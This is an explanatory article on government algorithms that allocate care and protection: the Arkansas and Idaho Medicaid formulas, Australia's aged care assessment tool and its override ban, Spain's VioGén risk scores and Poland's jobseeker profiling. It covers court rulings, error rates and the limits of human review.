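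The software vendor had used a version of the formula that did not account for diabetes. Fries later wrote that this had left about 19% of recipients worse off. He did not consider it an error, because New York used the same version, but his report found that the more common version fit Arkansas slightly better. The vendor had also coded cerebral palsy incorrectly, which produced wrong results for hundreds of people and in most cases lowered their hours. The vendor's president called the miscoding "an error on our part".

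Appeals had not exposed either fault. Of 196 people who appealed before the federal ruling, nine won, mostly Legal Aid clients who argued about procedure. Recipients who appealed within 10 days could keep their old hours until the hearing, but had to repay the state for the extra care if they lost. A person with cerebral palsy would have had to find a coding fault that the department had missed to show that the calculation was wrong. In internal emails, officials suggested that people who had not appealed had given up their right to challenge the cut. After some discussion, one official wrote that compensating them "feels like the right thing to do".

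### Coding errors and intended cuts

The coding faults account for only part of the lost care. In May 2016 the state found that the new system had reduced hours for 47% of recipients, or about 4,000 people. It said a substantial share of the others had gained hours, but gave no figures for the size of the gains or losses.

Those figures imply about 8,500 recipients. The diabetes omission would have affected 19% of them, or about 1,600 people, and the problem with cerebral palsy would have affected several hundred. Even if nobody had both conditions and everyone affected was among the 4,000 who lost hours, well over a thousand people lost hours for some other reason.

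The policy itself caused many of these cuts. The new system limited most people to fewer than 40 hours a week, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, and allowed more only for those who met special criteria, such as relying on a breathing machine. Someone who had been on 56 hours and did not meet the criteria would have lost more than 16 hours even if the software had worked perfectly. To give this person more hours, the state would have had to assign more to their whole group or let a nurse depart from the formula's figure.

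It is unclear which cause led to Dobbs's cut. The state quietly restored her hours during an appeal, around the time the cerebral palsy fault came to light, which suggests that the fault contributed. Brown, Richardson and colleagues report in *Challenging the Use of Algorithm-driven Decision-making in Benefits Determinations* that Ledgerwood, who also has cerebral palsy, had the same cut, from 56 hours to 32.

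### How the courts halted the Arkansas formula

Legal Aid won the federal case in November 2016 because the state had not adequately explained the cuts to recipients. A hearing officer had already overturned Ledgerwood's cut for the same reason, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Attorney fees awarded in Medicaid-hours suit*. The state improved its notices, which now listed the answers that had changed since the previous year, and resumed using the formula.

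Seven recipients, including Ledgerwood, then sued in state court, saying the formula had cut their hours by an average of 43%. In November 2017 the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order protecting their care, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood (Majority)*. In May 2018 Judge Wendell Griffen barred the state from using the formula for anyone. His ruling was based on the state's public notice of the new rule, which had not described the nature and significance of the change, and did not depend on whether the formula gave people the right hours.

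Legal Aid wanted nurses to set the hours again in the meantime. The state asked the federal Medicaid agency, and an official there, George Failla, replied that the agency would not approve "a subjective methodology such as professional discretion". De Liban called the state's enquiry slanted and pointed out that, until 2016, nurses had used their discretion alongside an electronic assessment. Because the state had taken away its nurses' authority, it had no other way to set hours when it lost the formula. By June, 870 applications were waiting and 1,360 people were due for their annual assessment.

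The state also tried to bring back the formula through an emergency rule. Griffen suspended the rule and held the department in contempt, though the state's Supreme Court later overturned the contempt finding. The department then adopted a new rule with proper notice, and Griffen's court lifted the ban.

From 2019 Arkansas used a simpler system that still relied on algorithms, according to *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account of the lawsuits from the recipients' side by the advocacy group TechTonic Justice. The new system classed 30% of the people on the programme as ineligible for any care, and many lost it before they could appeal. The state settled a lawsuit over this for almost $500,000 and agreed to fix the appeals process and explain cuts better. Nurses do not appear to have regained the power to set hours of care.

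### Idaho's budget formula

Idaho's Department of Health and Welfare built its own formula, which caps what the state will spend each year on each of about 3,600 adults. The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) explains how it worked. An assessor met the person, usually with a relative or guardian, and filled in a six-page form on needs such as feeding, dressing and mobility. The assessor then typed the answers into a computer. The software started from a fixed amount, called the "constant", and added or subtracted a sum for each answer. For one participant, K.C., the calculation for 2011–12 included these steps:

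constant: $24,476.75

age: −$3,190.68

living situation: +$8,881.87

running total: $30,167.94

After further adjustments, the software produced K.C.'s final budget. Each participant then had to propose a care plan that cost no more than their budget. A care manager checked whether the plan met the participant's needs, but also had to keep it within the budget.

In July 2011 Idaho changed the constant and the weights, according to Midpage (2015), a legal research service, and many budgets fell. Lecher reports cuts of up to 42%. The state's letters gave the new amount but no reason for the drop. When people asked how it had calculated the figure, the state called the formula a trade secret and refused to disclose it. The ACLU of Idaho, a civil liberties group, sued on behalf of participants in 2012, and the court restored the old budgets while the case continued.

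The lawsuit also exposed the data behind the formula. The state had begun with 3,512 participant records from 2009 and 2010 and discarded about 1,300 as plainly wrong. Many of the others had Medicaid numbers that matched nobody in the state's systems, or impossible amounts, such as a budget of $24 million for one person. In the end the software could use only 733 records. (The court put the loss at 66%, which seems to leave out the first 1,300. The state used 21% of the records it had started with.)

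The state argued that 733 records were enough to be statistically significant. Chief Judge B. Lynn Winmill replied that so many known errors suggested there were substantial unknown ones. A large sample can still be biased if the missing records differ from the rest, and a state analyst had found that one region was substantially underrepresented.

The department's staff estimated that the formula gave too little to between 10% and 15% of participants, or roughly 360 to 540 people. The department had never checked the real number, and it had not recalculated the formula every year, although it knew it should. A manager testified that lawyers had advised against testing or improving the formula during the lawsuit.

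### The ruling in *K.W. v. Armstrong*

Idaho once let people ask for a human review of the formula's figure, but later abolished the process. The officials who reviewed these budgets had the authority to override the formula, and they increased 62% of the budgets they reconsidered. The people who asked probably had the strongest cases, so this does not mean that 62% of all budgets were too low.

Participants could still appeal, first to one of two managers, who could raise a budget if the person's "health and safety" required it. No written standard defined that phrase, and people whose appeals failed at this stage did not learn why. At the next stage, a hearing officer could send the case back but not change the budget.

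Errors in the assessment were also hard to prove. The assessor copied scores by hand from a booklet of about 20 pages, and a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. Participants could look at parts of the booklet but could not use it at a hearing, because its publisher held the copyright. Hearings usually took two to four hours, after many more hours of preparation, and many participants had no state-paid help with this work. In March 2015, 859 participants had no guardian and did not live with a close relative.

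Winmill ruled in March 2016 that the system violated due process, the constitutional guarantee that the government will not take someone's property without a fair procedure. An appeals court had already held that the participants' benefits counted as property. To decide what procedure is fair, American courts weigh the person's interest, the risk of a wrong decision, the likely value of extra safeguards, and the cost to the government. The participants stood to lose essential care, and the state knew that its formula failed hundreds of them. Written standards would cost something to draft but might save money by shortening hearings. Winmill also held that the formula was so unreliable that it deprived people of benefits arbitrarily.

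The court gave the state 90 days to submit plans for improving the formula and testing it regularly. The state also had to define "health and safety", let people use the booklet to challenge their scores, and find everyone a competent representative before confirming a cut. Winmill did not demand perfection and accepted that the state could limit spending.

The two sides then agreed that the state would design a new budget tool with an outside consultant, work that might take two years, according to Justia's *K W et al v. Armstrong et al*. It took much longer. In 2024 the court appointed a special master, an independent expert, to speed it up, according to the ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong*.

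### Equal treatment and shared errors

Arkansas argued that its formula was fairer than relying on nurses' judgment, which could give people with the same needs different hours and was open to favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Australia's health department makes a similar argument for its aged care tool. Arkansas recipients replied that the state had shown no evidence of such bias. The concern is still reasonable, since nurses with wide discretion are bound to differ somewhat, and a formula gives the same hours for the same answers.

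But those hours can be consistently wrong. Suppose that ten people each need 40 hours a week. Nurses give five of them 36 hours and five of them 44, while a formula with a coding fault gives all ten 34. The nurses miss by 4 hours each time, and the formula misses by 6. Statisticians separate the two kinds of error like this, measuring spread by the standard deviation:

average squared error = spread² + shared error²

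nurses: 4² + 0² = 16

formula: 0² + 6² = 36

If the formula gave everyone 38 hours instead, its result would be 4, which is better than the nurses' result. An agency therefore needs to measure both kinds of error before it can say which method is fairer. Arkansas does not appear to have done so before the change.

A shared error can also be harder to notice. A recipient has grounds to complain if a neighbour with the same disability gets eight more hours, but identical awards look fair. However, once somebody finds a fault in a formula, the agency can correct it for everyone at once, which is much harder with the habits of many nurses. Arkansas gained little from this at first because nobody in the department could check the calculation.

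The formula's consistency also depends on the scores that nurses enter. De Liban says some people received wildly different scores at different assessments although their condition had not changed, while Fries says studies suggest this is rare. *Automation and the Fight for Healthcare* (Osman, Paul and Weil, 2025), which opposes all automation in this field, analysed five states' formulas for deciding who qualifies for home care. It found that the same person got significantly different results from state to state, even though all five formulas applied the same federal requirement.

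Missouri published a draft of its formula in 2018, before using it. Outside experts projected that the draft would end care for more than half of existing recipients. The final version ended care for far fewer.

States can also combine a formula with discretion. Fries had advised Arkansas to phase in the changes and let staff adjust the results, but he says officials did not listen. The formula would then give every nurse the same starting point, and the state could require a written reason for each override. This would limit favouritism, and a run of overrides for people with cerebral palsy might have led the department to find the coding fault.

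### Nebraska's interRAI assessment

Nebraska introduced an interRAI assessment for people with disabilities in 2025. Doug Straub, a 45-year-old who cannot speak and depends on carers to keep his airway clear, moved from the "high" funding tier to the "intermediate" one. This cut the funding for his day programme by about half, and he now shares an aide with two other people, according to the Flatwater Free Press' *Benefits slashed*. By the end of January 2026, 238 families had appealed, and the state's health department, which decides these appeals itself, had reversed none. The department says that 717 more people have gained access to services since it adopted the tool.

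The assessment seems unlikely to have been right in all 238 cases, given that families reported inaccuracies. In August the state hired a consulting firm to review the tool, as Dunker reported in *Nebraska HHS hires consultant to review disability assessment tool* (2026). By September nearly 900 people had lost funding, and Ohio and Indiana were also introducing the tool, according to KFF Health News' *Nebraska Pioneers AI Program To Remove Medicaid Funding For Residents With Disabilities* (2026).

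## Australian aged care: funding levels assessors cannot change

In November 2025 Australia made much the same change nationwide that Arkansas had made in 2016. Trained assessors still interview older people who need help at home and record what each can and cannot do. Software then decides how much help the government will fund, and assessors cannot change the result even if they think it is wrong.

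The programme, Support at Home, pays for services such as cleaning, food preparation and gardening, and is meant to help more people stay out of nursing homes. The federal health department runs it and pays outside organisations to do the assessments, under five-year contracts worth 1.5 billion Australian dollars, according to the Australian National Audit Office's *Aged Care Single Assessment System*.

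### From an interview to a funding level

The assessor works through a digital questionnaire called the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT). It has 13 sections, on subjects such as personal health, social support and the home, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *How aged care needs assessments work*. Where necessary, the assessor adds one or more of 11 clinically validated tests, such as those for mobility, memory or depression. An official told a Senate hearing that assessing someone with complex needs can take up to three hours, The Medical Republic reported in *What are human assessors good for*. Assessors therefore have direct knowledge of the person, which many reviewers of automated decisions lack.

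Two algorithms use the answers. One assigns the person to one of eight funding levels, worth from $10,731 a year at level 1 to $78,106 at level 8, according to the Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*. An error of one level changes a person's funding by $5,300 to $20,000 a year. The other algorithm sets a priority category, which affects how long the person waits for the money. On 30 June 2026, more than 106,000 people were waiting for their approved level of help, according to Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*.

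Internal papers that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom of information law describe three layers in the funding algorithm. For a hypothetical 84-year-old widower who cannot shower without help, the first layer covers what he can do for himself. The second covers how well his current arrangements meet his needs, so a daughter who visits every morning could affect the result. The third identifies any "compounding factors" that make his case more complex than those of people with similar abilities and help.

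The department describes the algorithm as a set of rules and told a reporter that it was not aware of anyone using AI to conduct the assessments, according to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA nitpicks ‘AI’ v ‘algorithm’ rather than answer the question*. Section 81-10 of the Aged Care Rules 2025 sets out the criteria for each level, but an official noted in an email in October 2025 that the Rules spelled out only the algorithm's first two layers. The third used regression equations, which give each factor a weight estimated from data. The Rules did not include these equations, so the widower could not have used the Rules to work out his own level.

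### How assessors lost the override

HelloCare (2025) reported that in May 2025 a guide still allowed assessors to accept the tool's result or adjust it, and that the software had buttons for doing so. The department reversed this in a new edition of its assessment manual, which it planned to release on 31 October, the day before Support at Home began.

According to the department's papers, assessors were not to use the override function to move someone from, say, level 3 to level 4. They could still override the tool to recommend certain short-term programmes, such as restorative or end-of-life care, or a place in a nursing home. Officials expected assessors to ask whether they could override the result for First Nations people. The prepared answer was no, though assessors should consider using culturally appropriate tests.

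Assessors could still use the override button in the permitted cases, but they had to give a reason. The department planned to monitor overrides and raise improper ones with the assessor's employer as part of managing the contract. The department promised to be "supportive and educational" while everyone adjusted, but an organisation that depends on a government contract has good reason to discourage its staff from using the button.

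The department said the change followed clear legal guidance. The assessment delegate, the official who formally approves a person's services and sets the funding level, must follow the Rules, which allow only the level that the algorithm produces. Assessors therefore could not lawfully override a result in November 2025, but this does not explain why the government wrote the Rules that way. Rintoul, in *Health officials reveal no audit on algorithm which assesses older Aussies*, attributes the ban on overrides to a government decision and reports that officials admitted there was no consultation on the final algorithm.

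At the Senate hearing, Senator Pocock asked what the point of a delegate was if the delegate could not override the tool. Delegates have other work, such as approving particular services, but their approval of the funding level was close to nominal review. They could not choose a different level and, until June 2026, could not send a finished assessment back to the assessor for amendment.

### What the trial data could support

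In April 2023 the department began a three-month trial of the IAT, which produced 22,002 assessments. It hired the consulting firm Taylor Fry to judge whether the data were fit for building a classification system. The firm mainly considered a system that would run alongside human funding decisions in 2024–25 rather than set the funding itself. It said it would be prudent to run such a system for a period without directly affecting anyone's funding. Its review did not cover whether the system would work well enough to replace a human decision-maker.

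There was also little data on how incontinence and geriatric depression affect the help people need. Fewer than 3% of participants, or fewer than about 660 people, took the test for each condition. Taylor Fry thought this was probably because the rest had not met the criteria for taking it.

The department later told assessment organisations that the algorithm "is built on data from over 22,000 assessments". That figure does not show how well the algorithm works. According to the Hindustan Times article, a thorough test would involve assessing a large number of people, seeing what care they need, and then finding out whether the services they get produce good results. The article found no public evidence that anyone had done this. Instead, experts had used the assessment answers to estimate how much support a person would need.

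According to the same article, each of the 11 clinical tests has its own error rate, and the errors compound. If an assessment used three tests that were each right 95% of the time, and their errors were independent, all three would be right in about 86% of cases (0.95³). Some, but not all, of these errors would change the funding level. Lynda Henderson, who helped design the system, spoke of "fury" that the tool had become a prescriptive algorithm.

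### Requests for review

People who disagree with their funding level have 28 days from receiving the decision to ask the department to reconsider it. According to Liao's *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*, they made 989 requests between November 2025 and early June 2026, compared with 170 in all of 2024–25. The monthly average rose from about 14 to about 140. By early June the department had finalised 606 of the requests.

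| Result | Requests | Share of the 606 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision affirmed | 92 | 15% |
| Decision varied or set aside | 132 | 22% |
| Request withdrawn | 215 | 35% |
| No legal standing | 102 | 17% |
| Unexplained | 65 | 11% |

Of the 224 decisions the department affirmed or changed, it changed 132, or 59%. This is not the algorithm's error rate because, as in Idaho, the people who ask for a review probably have the strongest cases. Others who received too little never ask, and may be too ill or may not know how the tool set their level.

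Dividing by all assessments would be just as misleading, because it would count everyone who did not ask for a review as correctly classified. The department completed more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25. At that pace, it would have completed about 117,000 in seven months, and the 132 changed decisions would be about 0.1% of them.

Review outcomes are also hard to interpret. If reviewers must apply the same Rules as delegates, they may have to affirm a funding level that is too low for the person, as long as the algorithm processed the answers correctly. A changed decision may reflect new medical evidence rather than a fault in the formula. Someone who withdrew a request may have got a new assessment, given up or died. The rise in requests is a good reason to investigate the tool, but estimating its error rate would require independent clinicians to reassess a random sample of people.

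### Motor neurone disease

Some of the clearest complaints were about long waits. Motor neurone disease progressively weakens the muscles, and someone who can walk when assessed may be unable to a few months later. Liao reports that the IAT's results repeatedly failed to reflect how urgent such cases were. MND Australia's *Ombudsman probe must go further on Aged Care algorithm* (2026) said in April that an inquiry into complaints alone would miss the central problem, the algorithm itself.

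On 3 June the government announced a priority pathway for people with the disease. Anne Ruston, the opposition's aged care spokeswoman, called this a confession, not a reform. The pathway was a sensible correction for one diagnosis, but people with other fast-moving illnesses still depended on the priority algorithm.

SocialMag's *Aide à domicile* describes another case, taken from the Commonwealth Ombudsman's October report. A family complained that their mother, who had a progressive neurological disease, faced a wait of 10 to 11 months despite considerable needs. An assessor who had met her might well have recognised that she could not wait that long, but would have had no power to change her category. This is a single complaint, so it does not show how common such waits are.

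### Correcting an answer, escalating a case and overriding a result

The government made two changes in mid-2026 that gave staff more to do about a doubtful result. Neither let them replace it.

Since 29 June, delegates have been able to return a finished assessment to the assessor, who can correct or add to the answers. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Aged Care Assessment Manual* (2026) lists this as a new function. The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing* reports that the algorithm then runs again and the delegate can see both the old and new results. If the assessor had mistakenly recorded that the widower could shower alone, correcting the answer might raise his level. The new function would not help him if every answer was right and the formula still gave him too little.

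Suppose 100 people receive too little funding, 30 because of a wrong answer and 70 because of the formula. Staff notice half the errors of each kind. They can help 15 people if they can only correct answers, but 50 if they can also override the result.

The new function could also tempt assessors to exaggerate. An assessor convinced that the widower needed level 5 could edit his answers to show greater need until the algorithm assigned it. That would help him, but it would also hide the fault from the department, which monitors the algorithm's results to decide what to refine. Letting assessors openly override the algorithm, with a written reason, would leave a much more useful record. Kathy Eagar, a professor and a prominent critic of the IAT, called the editing function a "potential workaround" that created extra inefficiencies and saved the department from admitting there was a problem.

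In July the government announced that assessors can refer complex cases to the department when the funding level does not seem to match the person's needs. Liao reports that the algorithm still determines the final funding level. Craig Gear, who heads the Older Persons Advocacy Network, welcomed the change as "a sensible approach" but wanted independent advocates to take part and the government to clarify how people could appeal.

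Escalation could help if a specialist notices evidence the assessor missed. But it also sends the case to someone who has not met the person, and people with fast-moving illnesses may not have time to wait.

### The Ombudsman's findings

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, which had already examined Australia's unlawful cancellations of jobseekers' payments, began investigating the IAT in April 2026. In its report of 26 October, it concluded that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026).

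The Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, wrote that the department had failed to understand important parts of the law it had drafted, and might still not understand them, according to Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*. He also thought that a reasonable person would lack confidence in the system's fairness and consistency.

Public information did not adequately explain how the tool turned answers into results, and the report said that without more transparency the tool was a "technological black box". The department published information about the funding algorithm on 6 October, 11 months after Support at Home began. Anderson welcomed this but said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could reproduce a person's result from it. The report also found that the department had not complied with two of the Robodebt commission's recommendations on automated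 decisions.

The department had also not made sure that assessment organisations met the quality-control terms of their contracts, or checked that all assessors had the required clinical qualifications, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*. This complicates the case for letting assessors override the algorithm, because that case depends on their having sound clinical judgement. It is also a problem for the algorithm itself, because unqualified assessors are more likely to enter wrong answers.

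The investigation did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or establish how often people received the wrong one, although Orange City Life reports Anderson as saying that many outcomes were inappropriate. The investigation's strongest evidence concerns how the department designed, explained and supervised the system. SocialMag says Anderson considered the weaknesses in these areas sufficient reason for an independent clinical evaluation.

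The most important of the report's ten recommendations was to change the law so that delegates could substitute their own decision when a result was clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. Anderson doubted that the July escalation route was enough.

### The department's reply

The department "noted" the recommendation on override, neither accepting nor rejecting it, and pointed to the escalation process. It defended the algorithm by citing the 22,000 trial assessments of 2023 and the more than 200,000 assessments of 2024–25, which it said had informed changes to the algorithm.

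Those numbers are large enough to be useful, but Anderson replied that the trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. This also helps to explain why, despite those trials, Liao reports evidence at a Senate hearing that the algorithm had never been trialled before its rollout. The department had tested the questions, but does not seem to have tested the final algorithm under the final rules, with no override.

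The department also argues that money for aged care is limited and that a standard method shares it out consistently, much as Arkansas argued for its formula. If assessors used overrides to raise 10,000 people by one level each, it would cost an extra $53 million to $200 million a year. Even the lower sum would pay for level 1 support for about 4,900 people, some of whom might otherwise have to wait longer.

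The department could limit spending without banning overrides, though. It could cap their total cost, ask for a second clinician's approval, or let assessors lower a level as well as raise it. It is also unclear how tightly the budget constrained the programme in 2025–26. Head Topics reports that Rebekha Sharkie, an MP from a small party, told Parliament the government had underspent by $1.4 billion. Sam Rae, the aged care minister, blamed providers' limited capacity.

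Rae had defended the tool in March, saying it was "doing a good job". After the Ombudsman's report, Rae and the health minister, Mark Butler, acknowledged in a joint statement that the assessment system "isn't always getting it right".

### The bill to restore override

*Human oversight not part of IAT review* (Egan, 2026) reports that in June Butler announced a three-month review of the IAT that left out human oversight. Ruston responded with a bill that would let qualified assessors vary the algorithm's result if, in their clinical judgement, it was wrong. The bill would also require decision notices to explain how the tool was used to reach the result, and give people assessed since 1 November 2025 a right to reassessment if they believed the algorithm had made a mistake.

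The Senate passed the bill around the beginning of July, with the governing Labor party opposed. Rae promised that the government would develop its own mechanism instead, Egan (2026) reported in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*. The opposition replied that only legislation could guarantee human review. The bill then stalled in August, when Labor moved to shut down debate, according to Aged Care Insite. A Senate committee examining Support at Home has also recommended changing the law immediately to let clinicians override the algorithms, Head Topics reports.

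The government has chosen a narrower and slower course. On 16 October it announced a further review route for exceptional circumstances, which it expects to open in January 2027. It has also commissioned an independent review of how the system sets funding levels and priorities, and expects to publish the report in the first half of 2027. If the independent review compares the algorithm's results with clinicians' judgements, it could provide an error rate, which cannot be calculated from the appeal figures. Until the law changes, assessors must accept the funding level even when they disagree with it.

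### Disability budgets by formula

The National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for Australians with disabilities, plans a similar system. It would assess each participant's support needs and then use computer-guided planning tools to generate a budget, according to Open Forum's *How computers decide who gets care*. Many people fear this will become "robo-planning".

An NDIS participant's protection will depend on which part of the process staff and tribunals can change. The power to order a new assessment would help a participant whose assessor had recorded a need wrongly. It would do little for someone whose assessment was accurate but whose budget was too low, because the same answers would go into the same formula. To help that person, a tribunal would need the power to set a different amount or to rule that the formula was unlawful. In Idaho, hearing officers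 could send a case back but could not change the budget.

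## Spain and Poland: staff who could override scores but rarely did

Unlike Australia's aged care assessors, Spanish police officers can override their software by raising the risk score it gives a victim of domestic violence. Polish job counsellors could move an unemployed person out of the category the computer had recommended. Both groups rarely used this power. Spanish officials say officers accept about 95% of scores, and Polish counsellors accepted more than 96% of the computer's recommendations.

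### How VioGén scores a case

Spain's Interior Ministry launched VioGén in July 2007 to estimate how likely a woman is to be attacked again by the same partner or former partner. Police use it everywhere except the Basque Country and Catalonia, which have their own systems, according to the BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed*.

When a woman reports violence, an officer interviews her and fills in a form. *La valoración policial del riesgo de violencia contra la mujer pareja* (González Álvarez, López Ossorio and Muñoz Rivas, 2018), a book published by the ministry, describes a version with 39 indicators covering the history of violence, the aggressor, the woman's vulnerability and her own view of the danger. The formula gives more weight to the indicators that research has linked most closely to repeat violence. Juan José López Ossorio, a psychologist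 who has worked on VioGén since early on, declined to disclose the exact formula to AlgorithmWatch, a German research group, for its article *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*.

The current rules are in *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), issued by the Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad, the ministry's security department. The formula is fixed, so new cases do not change it. It assigns one of four levels, and police must immediately apply the matching protection. Each level adds measures to those of the level below.

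| Level | Main police measures | Reassessment due within |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 24-hour contact number, safety advice, calls or visits | 60 days if court measures are in force, otherwise 90 |
| Medium | Occasional checks at home, work and the children's schools | 30 days |
| High | Frequent random checks on the aggressor's movements, request for an electronic tag | 7 days |
| Extreme | Constant protection in person | 72 hours |

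Officers may raise the level if they see signs of danger that the form does not capture, such as attempted strangulation. López Ossorio calls this the main indicator of lethal violence in relationships that are already physically violent, but in January 2026 the ministry was still planning to make it an indicator, according to El País' *El sistema Viogén ampliará sus indicadores de riesgo* (2026). An officer who saw bruises on a woman's neck would have had good reason to raise her level.

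Officers may not lower the level the software assigns. This protects women from officers who do not believe them, but it also prevents a unit from moving protection away from a case it thinks the software has overrated.

### Where the 95% comes from

González Álvarez and colleagues, citing a 2014 study, write that officers agree with the automatic result about 95% of the time. That figure predates the 39-indicator form and the 2025 rules. Officials still gave a figure of about 95% in a New York Times investigation, which The Star republished as *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), but they may have been repeating the old one.

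Police had made more than 7.1 million assessments by January 2025, so even a 5% override rate would mean they had changed about 356,000 of them.

According to the 2018 book, officers had specialised training, and the New York Times reports that police learn to overrule VioGén when the evidence justifies it. An officer who disagreed had to give reasons. Under the 2025 rules, the officer must produce a first score before the woman leaves the station and has up to 72 hours to finalise it. Under the same rules, the interview should have no time limit "as far as possible".

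That may be hard to achieve in a busy unit. The BBC reports that the National Police's family and women's unit in Málaga deals with about 10 new reports a day. *La protección policial por violencia de género supera los 103.000 casos activos*, in El Periódico de Ceuta, reports that at the end of January 2026 police were monitoring 25 women at extreme risk, 953 at high, 14,566 at medium and 87,937 at low. At the intervals in the table, these existing cases alone require at least 1,600 reassessments a day. If VioGén's roughly 31,000 police users shared the work equally, each would do one about every 20 days, but officers in specialised units do far more.

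The number of active cases has also grown. It was around 60,000 when *Machine learning for risk assessment in gender-based crime* (2021) described the system, and 106,992 in November 2026, according to *VioGén vigila 107.000 casos y arrastra fallos de protección* (Elia, 2026).

### Low scores and killings

In January 2026 a 33-year-old woman was murdered in Alhaurín el Grande, near Málaga. VioGén had rated her low risk, according to La Voz de Galicia's *Bajo la lupa el sistema de protección VioGén* (2026). Madrid's regional government says that three of the last four women killed there since October 2025 were also rated low risk, and it has asked for a thorough review of the questionnaires.

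Australia's ABC News counts 274 women killed by current or former partners after police had entered them into VioGén. The New York Times examined a judicial review of 98 such killings and found that VioGén had scored 55 of the women, or 56%, at negligible or low risk.

Those deaths do not by themselves show that the scores are useless, because 85% of the women in the system had negligible or low scores in January 2026. If the scores were unrelated to the risk of being killed, about the same share of the women killed would have had such scores, but only 56% did. On these figures, a woman with a higher score was about four times as likely to be killed, even though she had more protection. The comparison is rough, since the killings happened in earlier years and a woman's level changes over time.

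Still, police could have given many of those 55 women more protection by raising the score. It is not known how often an officer had a reason to do so. A higher level might also not have been enough. The BBC's article is about Lina, a woman who was killed after a medium score. Elia reports that eight women had restraining orders in place when they died.

### Evidence that the form works

The developers built the form by comparing cases with and without repeat violence, and validated it on 6,613 cases. They then tested it on 7,147 new reports from October and November 2016. According to González Álvarez and colleagues, the scores still predicted both repeat violence and its severity. The developers had designed this first form to miss few women who would be attacked again, accepting more false alarms. A second form, which police use for later reassessments, was meant to reduce false alarms.

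They also argue that an automatic formula reduces subjectivity among tens of thousands of officers. This is plausible, for the same reason that Arkansas gave for its care formula. The validation compared scores with later violence, which supports the claim that the scores contain useful information. But it did not compare them with the predictions officers would have made without the form. To show that the scores are better than an experienced officer's own judgement, the ministry would need to have officers record a prediction first and then compare the two.

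Police protection makes the scores harder to test. If police guard a woman rated at extreme risk and nobody attacks her, the score looks like a false alarm even if it was right. At the bottom of the scale, where protection was lightest, 8% of women rated at negligible risk and 14% of those rated at low risk later reported further harm, according to ministry figures in the New York Times. The scores ranked these two groups in the right order, but women in both were still at risk.

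Belén Crego, the official in charge of VioGén, points to a fall of more than 20% in killings since Spain began keeping these statistics. New laws, specialised courts and shelters could also have contributed.

### The 2025 revision

A new version, VioGén 2, has been running since October 2024, and the new police protocol took effect in mid-2025. According to Spain's Ministry of Territorial Policy (2025), the revision added indicators, recalibrated the formula and linked more police databases.

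The protocol also abolished the lowest level, "risk not appreciated", because some women at that level had later suffered serious attacks. The change gave women at the lowest level more help by default, though renaming a level does not make the predictions more accurate. Under the older rules, these women received much the same help as anyone else reporting a crime. They now get a 24-hour police contact and regular reassessments while their cases are active.

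Police must also tell each woman her level and the main reasons for it, and record that they have done so. This could help to expose mistakes, because a woman who learns that police consider her at low risk can mention something the officer forgot to ask about. But when Eticas, a Spanish group that audits algorithms, interviewed women for *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, only 35% knew their score.

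The ministry planned another overhaul for 2026. Besides strangulation, it intended to add indicators for online abuse, assaults during pregnancy and threats to kill the children, and to drop existing ones that no longer predict violence.

### Poland's three profiles

Poland began sorting unemployed people by computer in 2014. Its job centres had little money for training or subsidised work, and in 2011 fewer than 13% of registered jobseekers received any such help. The labour ministry wanted more control over who got it.

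The software used a questionnaire with 24 questions. It took the answers to eight of them, such as age and education, from the person's record, and a counsellor entered the rest during an interview. Each answer scored between 0 and 8 points, with a higher score meaning that the person seemed harder to employ. The software combined the points into two totals, for "distance from the labour market" and "readiness" to return to it, and compared them with fixed thresholds to choose a profile:

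- **Profile I** gave access to job offers and, where justified, a few other services.
- **Profile II** gave access to the widest range of help, including training and subsidised jobs, but imposed more obligations.
- **Profile III** removed the duty to look for work but excluded people from the regular programmes. The special programmes meant for them were hardly available.

HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research, reports that 2% of unemployed people were in profile I, 65% in profile II and 33% in profile III. Single mothers, disabled people and people in rural areas were more likely to end up in profile III, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*.

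The questions left little room for individual circumstances. Counsellors could record only one main reason for a person's registration. Many people registered partly to get public health insurance, and giving that reason instead of help with finding work counted against them. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* reports that the ministry also advised counsellors to hide the questionnaire and its fixed answers from jobseekers to prevent cheating. This made it hard for jobseekers to notice when a counsellor had recorded something wrongly.

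### Why counsellors rarely changed a profile

The counsellor formally made the final choice. By an often-quoted figure, counsellors changed 0.58% of profiles, while *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) reports that they changed fewer than 4%.

Staff at Polish job centres seem to have disagreed with the computer more often than they overrode it. In an official evaluation reported by AlgorithmWatch, 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted the system changed.

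Counsellors had to justify their choice only if they departed from the recommended profile, so accepting a profile was easier than rejecting one. The job centres were also short of staff and complained about high caseloads. Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025), in *How Context Matters*, found that policy, the organisation of the job centres, professional norms and the technology all affected how well counsellors could oversee the system. A tendency to trust computers therefore only partly explains why counsellors rarely overrode it.

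Some counsellors changed the outcome another way, by adjusting the answers they entered so that the software would produce the profile they wanted. The records would then show an accepted recommendation, although the counsellor had in effect overridden it.

### The end of the Polish scheme

The Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights group, studied statistics from 100 job centres and called for jobseekers to have a right to appeal against their profile. The ministry had kept the scoring secret, but released it after an administrative court ruled that it was public information.

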